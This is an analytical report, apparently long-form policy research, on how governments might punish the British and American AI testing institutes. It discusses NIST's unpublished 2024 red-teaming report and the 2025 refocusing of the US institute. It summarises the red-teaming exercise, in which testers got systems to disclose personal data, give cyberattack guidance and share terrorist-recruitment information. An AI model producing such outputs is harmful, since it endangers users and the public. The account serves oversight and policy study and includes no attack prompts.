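# Which AI Testing Findings Would Most Likely Provoke Political Retaliation Against Government Safety Institutes

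## Government AI testing bodies and the ways they can be punished

Britain and the United States each have a small government body that tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to find out what they can do and what harm they could help people cause. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate, or ordinary internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department.

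Neither body is a regulator, and neither can license a model, fine a developer or stop a release. They produce information, so most ways of punishing them involve stopping that information or replacing the people who produce it.

### What they test, and by whose leave

A cyber test typically gives a model vulnerable software or a simulated network and measures how far it gets in breaking in. Biological and chemical tests measure whether the model's help would bring someone closer to making a weapon. Safeguard testers try to get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. In autonomy tests, evaluators give a model a long task with little supervision and watch what it does. The AI Security Institute reports that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months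 earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The two bodies have different official missions. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It must also represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the centre in March 2026. Two concern the spread of American AI at home and abroad, and none mentions safety. AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It also researches alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and control (limiting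 the damage if it does not). A damning result about an American model therefore conflicts with part of CAISI's mission, but not obviously with AISI's.

Both depend on developers' goodwill. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with partners including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Political officials also influence the terms. By the time the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it had renegotiated the older ones to fit directives from the Commerce secretary, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

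Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model without new legislation. They recall that in September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Wanting to review models first is different from wanting to punish AISI, and nothing in the episode points to a British finding as the cause. But the episode showed that another government can cut off AISI's access to new models with a request.

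### Budgets and names

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole and, within that, "up to" $10 million for CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The passage sets no minimum for CAISI.

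The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would add about $16 million to CAISI's budget and bring it to $27 million, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing. That implies a current budget nearer $11 million than $10 million. About $5 million of the increase is for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them. The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. Congress can ignore the request, but the administration would not have made it if it wanted to starve the centre of funds.

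AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. A column in Mint reports £240 million in government funding in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million would last between three and four years at that rate, so it probably covers several years and includes the annual budget. An opinion column is a weaker source than a government account, but the annual figure is roughly consistent with Associated Press reporting. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British body's annual budget, which implies about $80 million.

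CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mandate. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The next day NIST changed its general page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. Under the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Agencies do not have to alter historical documents, and NIST still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2 under the new letterhead. The center may get a fourth name, since a House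 bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI.

### The levers, from easiest to hardest

The table ranks six ways to punish a government testing body by how few people must agree to use them. The ranking is a judgement, and it fits the US government better than the UK's.

| Lever | Who holds it in Washington | Who holds it in London |
|---|---|---|
| Control of publication | The head of NIST and the Commerce secretary, and the White House through them | The science secretary and the department's senior officials |
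| Removal of the director | The Commerce Department, and the White House through it | The department's permanent secretary (its top civil servant), under civil-service rules |
| Reporting line | The president and the Commerce secretary | The prime minister for a move between departments, the science secretary within the department |
| Mandate | The Commerce secretary, unless Congress writes one into law | The science secretary |
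| Staffing | The Commerce Department, under federal personnel rules | The department, under civil-service hiring rules |
| Appropriation | Congress, on the president's request | The Treasury and the department; the House of Commons votes the department's total |

A testing body's superiors can order it to stop publishing with a single message. Testing can continue, staff can keep their jobs, and outsiders notice only when expected reports fail to appear. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. A halt can also be partial. A NIST listing shows that the centre, under its new name, has published guidance on handling incidents during model training and testing.

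Removing a director attracts more attention, though in Washington it is hardly more difficult. The Senate must confirm the head of NIST but not the director of CAISI, and in April 2026 one CAISI director took office and left within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed in May as head of NIST, has since also served as CAISI's acting director. In London, ministers do not normally hire or fire civil servants, so a minister who wants to remove an official has to persuade the permanent secretary or wait for a contract to end.

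Changing whom a testing body reports to can change who sees its findings first. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity, that CAISI's officials now reported informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Some critics fear that findings will be softened to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. In October, Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it answers to him and his chief of staff, and its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and the head of the federal personnel agency. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead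 his Super Intelligence Force*, so on paper any order to CAISI still has to go through the Commerce Department.

Rewriting an institute's mandate takes drafting and usually an announcement. The Commerce Department rewrote CAISI's in June 2025 without needing Congress. AISI's mandate is just as open to revision, and ministers could narrow it as well as widen it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of AI auditors, which they say would require a conscious political decision to widen its mandate.

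Pressure on staffing works slowly but does lasting damage. AISI has over 100 technical staff and pays them less than private companies would. A hiring freeze or a year of uncertainty leads such people to return to the companies they were testing, without any dismissals.

Budget cuts rank last in Washington because cutting an appropriation takes a public vote of both chambers. But where Congress sets only a spending ceiling, the Commerce Department has some room to spend less without a vote. Budget cuts probably rank higher in London, because AISI is one directorate in a large department and the science secretary can move money within that department with far less formality than a US budget cut requires.

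### What the law protects

Very little protects either body. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, which would give the centre the legal foundation it lacked. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's summary, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, describes cooperation with industry as voluntary, so CAISI would still depend on developers' goodwill as much as before. A law of this kind makes a body harder to abolish, but it would stop a secretary from withholding a report only if Congress added a duty to publish.

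AISI has no statute of its own either. Parliament has given one to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which must by law produce Britain's official economic forecasts and has legal discretion over how it produces them. AISI's scientists have the ordinary protections of civil servants. Whistleblower law in both countries gives some protection to people who lose their jobs for disclosing wrongdoing, but it does not stop a finding from being withheld.

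### Telling retaliation from its lookalikes

Retaliation here means harm that someone does to a testing body or its staff because of what the body found or what they expected it to find. Losing a director, having a report suppressed and having a budget cut all count as harm, but public abuse counts only if it has further consequences. The motive can be hard to establish because governments also change priorities for reasons of their own, keep attack methods secret for good security reasons, and let offices fight over responsibilities, all of which can lead to the same actions. Four tests help to distinguish retaliation from these other causes.

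The first is timing, meaning how soon the act followed the finding or the news that one was coming. Timing is weak evidence in CAISI's case. Between April and November 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing, changed its name and acquired an informal line to the White House, so almost any test result in that period would have been followed closely by some upheaval.

The next test is whether those responsible gave a reason and applied it consistently in similar cases. The lack of a stated reason proves little, since departments rarely explain personnel decisions. Another test is selectivity, meaning whether the act affected only the body or report that caused embarrassment. The September 2026 renaming is an easy case on this point because it applied to every agency in the executive branch.

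The last test is whether the same act would have happened without the finding. This test matters most and needs the strongest evidence, ideally drafts, budgets or messages that predate the finding.

In an invented case, a testing body in a third country tells its ministry on 3 March that the safeguards of a model called Heron failed in 40 of 50 attempts to get instructions for a toxin. The minister likes to appear in public with executives of the company that developed Heron. On 12 March the ministry orders the body to hold all its reports for a security review. On 30 March it declines to renew the director's contract, citing savings. On 2 April it releases a report on a foreign model that contains more attack detail than the Heron report. It later emerges that the ministry had drafted a rule in January sending only reports on toxins for security review, and that in February it had listed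 five directors' posts for cuts, including this one.

The timing of both acts looks suspicious, at nine and twenty-seven days. Security is a plausible reason to hold a report about toxins, but a ministry with that worry would hardly have released the foreign report first. The savings cited for the cuts match a list that already existed. The hold spared a foreign developer and affected a favoured one, whereas the cuts also affected four other directors. Without the Heron result, the January rule would still have delayed the Heron report for a while, but nothing suggests that the ministry would have held everything.

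The blanket hold was probably retaliation. The delay to the Heron report was probably partly retaliation and partly the result of a rule already in preparation. The director's departure does not count as retaliation unless the ministry already knew in February how the Heron tests were going. The definition covers expected findings, so a list drawn up for fear of one would count.

Tests for retaliation that rely on the timing of official acts, or on comparing them, miss self-censorship. If testers who have seen retaliation leave the worst result out of their next report, the ministry has done nothing that could be dated or compared. Such omissions usually become known only when someone leaves and talks, or a draft leaks.

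## The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

In August 2025, Wired reported that NIST had held back a report on an exercise from October 2024. Outside researchers had spent two days attacking AI systems from four companies and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

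The exercise was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched in spring 2024. CAISI's predecessor did not run it, so the case concerns NIST itself, but both were under the same Commerce secretary.

### The exercise

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told NIST to write "rigorous standards" for it, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In May 2024, NIST invited developers to submit language models to an ARIA pilot, the law firm Mintz (2024) reported. The pilot had three levels: tests of the model itself, red teaming, and field tests with people using the system as they normally would. In its pilot plan, NIST (2024) asked red teamers to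 identify what could go wrong with an application and how, and to stress-test its safeguards.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, recruited the attackers. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, also co-wrote NIST's plan. Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifying round in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled, according to the organisers' own account, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Entrants tried to make three language models fail at everyday jobs, pushing a meal planner towards harmful food advice, a travel adviser towards factual errors, and a film and television guide towards giving away endings.

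The 30 highest scorers then went to Arlington, Virginia, for CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held from 24 to 26 October. (The Decoder gives about 40 participants, but the organisers, one of the tested companies and one of the testers all give 30.) That tester recalls in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* talking there with staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office, so people in several parts of the government knew about the exercise.

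Four companies had applied to have their products attacked. Meta entered Llama, a language model that anyone can download; Synthesia entered software that makes videos with lifelike avatars; Anote entered a platform for building AI models; and Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, entered a security system. The testers worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories of risk taken from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. The organisers also asked them to report whether the guidance's categories were useful to someone attacking a real system.

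### The results and the number 139

The testers got systems to disclose personal data, give guidance for cyberattacks and, in Llama's case, share information about joining terrorist groups. They also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use in practice, according to The Decoder, so NIST would have been publishing criticism of its own work.

The figure of 139 comes from Wired, and no other public account confirms it. Kennedy and colleagues, writing a year after the exercise, mention "scientifically significant results" but give no count of successful attacks, and neither do the tester's blog posts. Synthesia did publish numbers for its own product, and they are hard to reconcile with widespread failure. By its count, testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, and its systems caught every attempt to copy a person without consent. Testers also made more than 75 attempts to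 produce harmful videos, and one got through, with confusing medical claims about sunlight and cancer.

Synthesia had a commercial interest in that account. If it is accurate, nearly all of the 139 came from the other three products. But the two counts may measure different things. Synthesia uses human moderators behind its automatic filters, so testers might have counted a script that passed the filter as a success, while the company counted it as blocked because a moderator then rejected it. There is also no public definition of "new" here, so the 139 could be separate methods, or they could be successful outputs, many of them small variations on one idea.

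The count is believable, at between four and five per tester over two days. But it is little help in judging how unsafe the products were, because nobody has published how many attacks failed.

### Why the report stayed unpublished

There is good evidence that a report existed. In *unofficial publication* (September 2025), the same tester wrote that "the report we wrote" had never come out, and that it documented the vulnerabilities and the exploits. The post places this in January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. It also credits Wired's story, but the tester knew about the report firsthand.

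The evidence about motive is thinner and consists of anonymous statements to one magazine. One former NIST employee said that even under Biden it had been "very difficult" to release such studies, and compared this with past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. No memo or email about the decision is public, and no one has said on the record who made it or on what day.

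The anonymous accounts also point to different administrations. One participant suspected resistance to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a subject, and another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. Both explanations fit a decision that the new administration made or shaped, whereas fear of a clash with an incoming administration fits a decision by officials still working for the old one. The January 2025 date is compatible with either, because Trump took office on the 20th.

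There are several innocent explanations. NIST is slow to publish. Its report on the ARIA pilot appeared in November 2025, more than a year after the online round. A careful agency would also hold a document full of working attacks on products from four known companies until the companies had fixed the faults, although that would explain a delay or a trimmed version better than no publication at all. And Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which removed the instruction behind much of NIST's red-teaming work. The former employee's remark about the Biden years also weakens the political explanation, since it suggests that the report might have gone unpublished under any president.

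Still, that month was an awkward time to publish this report. Synthesia's part of the exercise used NIST's "information integrity" category, which covers false and misleading content, and testers checked whether the company's filters would stop political content and identity-based hate. An official document that graded companies on such things would have reached people who regarded much of this work as censorship. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists by April 2025. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for much the same kind of red teaming, while asking NIST to remove "misinformation" and DEI from its risk framework.

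Officials in January could not have known those details, but they could easily have guessed the general direction. Expected hostility was probably the main reason for withholding the report, with odds of perhaps two in three. If it wasn't, the main reason was most likely slow clearance or the loss of Biden's order.

Wired's sources described the report as one of several AI documents that NIST did not publish. The Decoder's summary, the organisers and the tester do not name the others. Until someone does, the evidence that the report was part of a pattern is only as reliable as Wired's sources.

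### What NIST published instead

The pilot's report is a useful comparison because NIST released it under Trump. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations in the same three everyday settings of television, meals and travel. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. NIST (2025) told testers that a television spoiler represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, breaking a user's dietary rules represented risks such as harmful bias, and a made-up travel route represented a model confidently stating something false.

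The published report contains many failures. In one set of calibrated judgements, annotators found that an application had broken its rules in 49 cases and followed them in 218. Refusing something the user was entitled to could also count as a violation, so the measure did not simply reward caution. The meal planner that the report uses as an example scored 6.3 for validity and reliability, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. But the report identifies that product only as "Application C", and the worst failure it describes for it concerns recipes.

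NIST has also published an account of a later red-teaming competition with the company Gray Swan, for which CAISI contributed the analysis method. More than 400 people attacked 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. This is broader evidence that safeguards fail than anything Wired attributed to the CAMLIS exercise.

So proof that safeguards can be broken was not enough to keep a report from being published. The CAMLIS report differed from the published ones in several ways. Its companies were publicly known, its harms included politically loaded ones, it criticized NIST's own guidance, and it was ready in the month the administration changed. One withheld report is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most. Timing is the strongest candidate, because Wired's sources described fear of an administration whose tolerance nobody had yet tested.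 The politically loaded harms come next, since the Action Plan later objected to some of the same categories.

### Why this was not retaliation

There is no public sign that anyone punished NIST or its staff over the exercise. Those who lost out were outside the agency, mainly companies that might have learned how their products would hold up and how to use the guidance. According to Wired's sources, officials withheld the report to avoid trouble they expected, which is anticipatory withholding. If a Trump appointee stopped the report after 20 January because of its contents, that would count as retaliation. Knowing who made the decision and when would settle the classification, but both facts are missing.

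Caution may have spread beyond the government. When Kennedy and colleagues described the CAMLIS exercise in October 2025, they called NIST "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". Yet Synthesia had already named the agency publicly, and they thanked colleagues at NIST in the same paper. Reva Schwartz, a co-author, had helped write NIST's plan for the pilot. A confidentiality agreement could explain the phrase just as well as caution.

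Withheld findings can make forecasters underestimate the risk of retaliation. The chance that a finding leads to a reprisal is the chance that it gets out multiplied by the chance that it provokes a reprisal once it is out. Suppose a testing body produces 100 findings. Eighty are harmless, and 20 would anger the government, each with a 50% chance of bringing a reprisal if released. If staff withhold 16 of the 20 and publish the rest, an observer would see 84 published findings and about two reprisals, and would estimate the risk of publishing at a little over 2%. The real risk is 50% for a finding that would anger the government.

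Sorting the published findings by type helps, but it leaves only four dangerous ones to learn from, and staff will have chosen the mildest. If they become frightened enough to hold back all 20, the reprisals stop altogether. An absence of reprisals can therefore mean either that the government is tolerant or that the testing body is too intimidated to publish. Forecasters have to estimate what would happen if a given finding came out, and separately how likely it is to come out.

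Wired's story offers a weak check on whether the fear was justified. It revealed the gist of the results, and the ARIA programme carried on. The pilot report followed three months later, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. The officials may have overestimated the danger, but a magazine article about an unpublished document, ten months after the event, gave the administration much less to react to than a report under NIST's name would have in January 2025. By then NIST had also avoided the confrontation, so the administration had little left to punish.

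This case became known only because so many outsiders took part. Thirty testers and the staff of four companies knew about the exercise, and some of them had helped to write the report. When government staff confidentially test a single developer's model, far fewer people can notice that a result is missing, and most of them have signed confidentiality agreements. Withholding is therefore probably more common than this one case suggests, and most common for private tests of frontier models, whose results matter most.

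## The refocusing of the American institute in 2025

The red-teaming exercise of October 2024 covered misinformation, identity-based hate and cyberattacks. By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration had removed misinformation and discrimination from the American institute's mandate but kept cyberattacks. It had also renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), after a few weeks in which the institute seemed likely to lose most of its staff. These changes were a severe reprisal if a test result prompted them. Even if they only reflected a new government's policy, they help forecasters identify which findings CAISI will probably never produce.

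### January to July 2025

The institute's future was in doubt before Trump took office. In December 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying Congress to make it permanent. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, thought NIST was an efficient place for such work. But Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, which had created much of NIST's new work, and Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Senate commerce committee, was a vocal critic of it.

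Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. The repeal did not close the institute, but on the same day the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, most of whom are recent hires with few job protections. Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It required his advisers to review everything that agencies had done on Biden's instructions, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

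Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. She announced her departure on LinkedIn and called the institute's future "bright" (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She had helped write Biden's order as one of his economic advisers (Whitford, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, 2025). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had announced before the inauguration that she was leaving for a nonprofit, so neither body had a permanent head.

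On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The American delegation included nobody from the institute. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance also promised to keep AI free of ideological bias and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Opposition to foreign regulation later became part of CAISI's mandate. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

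Eight days later, there were reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, thought this might end the institute, because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. NIST fired only dozens of employees, and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote on 6 March, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". By then the personnel office had added a paragraph to its memo to make clear that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone.

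Also in March, Wired reported that NIST had changed the research agreement for outside scientists who worked with the institute. According to the story, which EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners. It instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". One working group now had to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

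On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, announced the new name and mandate. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he claimed that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the department's AI standards were voluntary, and the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. Lutnick had sounded quite different at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier, when he praised NIST's AI scientists and offered the agency's voluntary cybersecurity standards as a model for AI.

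On 23 July, the day the action plan came out, Trump signed the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the signing, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

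### What went, what stayed and what came in

The institute's original mandate was broad. In May 2024 the Commerce Department published a strategy under which the institute would deal with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). FedScoop reported that the strategy also discussed ways to detect AI-generated text, images and sound. According to B&T's *Trump wants America First AI in a bid to remove AI safety*, the old research agreement had encouraged partners to find and fix biases relating to gender, race, age or wealth.

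The table sets that mandate beside the one that Lutnick and the action plan left in place by the end of July 2025.

| Subject | Under the 2024 mandate | By July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth | A research task for outside partners | Gone from the research agreement and absent from Lutnick's mandate |
| Misinformation | Part of the work on synthetic content | Gone, and the action plan asks NIST to delete it from its risk framework too |
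| Labelling AI content and tracing its origin | An active line of research | Gone from the research agreement and absent from Lutnick's mandate |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Core tests | Core tests, and the only risks that Lutnick named as examples |
| Deceptive or uncontrollable models | Part of the remit | Absent from Lutnick's mandate; the action plan recommends research on control |
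| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, with CAISI as industry's main contact in government |
| Foreign models | Not a named task | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence, and comparisons with American models |
| Other governments | A planned network of allied institutes | Opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |

The last row shows the sharpest reversal. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes the Commerce Department's plan, announced with the 2024 strategy, for a global network of AI safety institutes. Lutnick instead told CAISI to represent American interests against foreign regulators. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, described this as a shift from collaboration to an interest in "capture", but acknowledged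 that the original institute had also been a place for America to show its dominance.

Kelly had built up the institute's work on synthetic content in particular. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 she described watermarking, a way of marking AI output so that software can recognise it later, as a focus of the institute. A NIST announcement shows that the institute was still inviting researchers to propose work on the subject that October. Ball argued that the institute's staff mostly cared about catastrophic risks, whereas NIST, its parent, was preoccupied with bias and misinformation. If he was right, removing discrimination from the mandate mainly took a topic away from outside partners, while removing content provenance ended work by the institute's own staff.

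### No test result came first

The two executive orders and Lutnick's statement cite no result from the institute's tests. These officials complained readily, so if they were punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding, they would probably have mentioned it. Ball wrote that many people in Washington believed the institute was helping to make AI "woke" or to censor it, but he had looked and knew of no document it had published that fitted the description.

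The institute was blamed for the behaviour of companies' products, which it had neither caused nor measured. Trump's procurement order gives three examples of ideological bias: a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, one that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and one that would not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Users found these by playing with commercial software. Elon Musk was already citing the nuclear example in March, when he was leading the administration's cost-cutting and running his own AI company. According to Ball, critics blamed such behaviour on "AI safety policy", and he thought they had a point about the Biden administration, which had used the phrase for everything from biased algorithms to human extinction.

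NIST's unpublished red-teaming report probably didn't prompt the refocusing either. Another part of the agency ran the exercise, and the public didn't hear of the report until August 2025, after the refocusing was complete. Someone in the new administration may have read it privately in January. The institute had had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, so a confidential test of some company's model may also have angered an official without leaving a public record. But the new policy doesn't look like a response to such a result, because it kept the cyber and biological tests that would have produced one. There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that any particular finding played a significant part.

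### Punishment or policy

There is still a decent case that the administration was punishing the institute for being Biden's project. Its director, who had helped write his executive order on AI, was gone 16 days after the inauguration. The White House then sent a delegation to an AI summit without the institute's staff. Lutnick later accompanied the change of name with an accusation of censorship, which went well beyond announcing new priorities. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told Wired that the new wording came "pretty much" straight from the White House and that she wasn't surprised the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". Her account describes an institute making concessions under threat, but Wired could not establish whether anyone at the White House had been involved.

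People outside the government were afraid too. In March, a researcher at one of the institute's partner organisations spoke to Wired only anonymously, for fear of reprisal. In July, critics of the procurement order asked Route Fifty for anonymity for the same reason (*Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'*, 2025). These fears are poor evidence that reprisals took place, but they do show that some of the institute's partners already had a reason to keep unwelcome results to themselves.

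The case for an ordinary change of policy is stronger, mostly because there were signs that the change was coming anyway. Trump had promised the repeal before he took office. Ball had written in November 2024 that many Republicans saw "AI safety" as a progressive cause or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies. The House Science Committee had also passed an AI Advancement and Reliability Act for a similar centre in 2024. In early February 2025 its Republican champion, Jay Obernolte, was planning to bring back a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). This was about four months before Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the name, and Obernolte wanted the institute to survive.

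The breadth of the threatened firings is also evidence that they, at least, were not retaliation. The administration was targeting probationary staff across the whole government. At NIST, the cuts would also have hit more than half of the people running the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories and has nothing to do with testing AI. Axios could not say at the time whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or because its staff were the easiest to fire. The staff kept their jobs, which makes the second explanation more likely. The administration could have used a memo, a cost-cutting team and the vacant director's post to get rid of the institute, but it did not.

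NIST chose what to remove from the new research agreement by subject. It cut terms that the administration was also removing elsewhere, including at the Department of Education, where officials were archiving and deleting documents that mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion. It did not cut the topics on which the institute had produced embarrassing results.

The reasons officials gave are the least consistent part of the record. Trump's January order cited barriers to innovation and applied that reason to every action taken under Biden's order. Lutnick's reason was harder to follow, because he accused his predecessors of using national security as a cover and then made national security the centre of CAISI's work. The Commerce Department's press office did not immediately reply when CIO Dive asked how the new centre differed from the old one. The time between a test finding and the refocusing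 can't be measured, because there is no finding to count from.

Dropping discrimination from the institute's work is a borderline case, because a reprisal for an expected finding also counts as retaliation. It would qualify if officials dropped the topic because they feared a test would show a favoured company's model marking down black loan applicants. Vance's speech in Paris suggests another motive. He objected to governments deciding which opinions count as misinformation, whatever any study of those opinions might find. On that reading, the administration rejected the question itself rather than a particular answer, so "refocusing" is the better word. That word also fits the administration's treatment of the institute as Biden's project, which was hostile but unrelated to its results.

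Carvao (2025) took the renaming more seriously than most of those who called it a rebranding. In July, he described a pivot from stressing long-term risk and public accountability to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". This is a fair description of Lutnick's statement, but a less convincing one of what CAISI was going to test.

### How much of the work survived

Several people who had feared for the institute in February were relieved by the summer. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". In June he welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in a statement published by his organisation (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Two software and technology trade groups also approved. In July, Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the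 White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) was enthusiastic about the plan's section on testing frontier models for national security risks. IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* also praised the plan for this emphasis.

These sources have their own interests. Carson's group lobbies the government, and his statement also asked Congress for more resources for CAISI, which gave him a reason to be complimentary. One of the researchers who spoke anonymously to Wired complained that people in the field were courting Republicans to keep their influence.

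The action plan would have CAISI lead the government's evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. These risks include radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as the biological and chemical weapons that Lutnick had named. CAISI would also help set security standards for data centres, improve the government's response to AI incidents and gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. The plan recommends giving priority to hiring leading AI researchers. Parts of this went further than Biden's institute had gone.

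The administration was proposing cuts to NIST's budget at the time, and experienced staff were leaving. But Carson was right that the core of CAISI's subject matter survived. CAISI could still embarrass American developers over cyberattacks and weapons, and it gained a more explicit duty to look for faults in Chinese models.

The old vocabulary continued to disappear after the summer. In 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that Biden's officials had set up, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National (2026), NIST said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, and linked the change to Trump's action plan. Its six task groups still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

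### Findings that became unlikely

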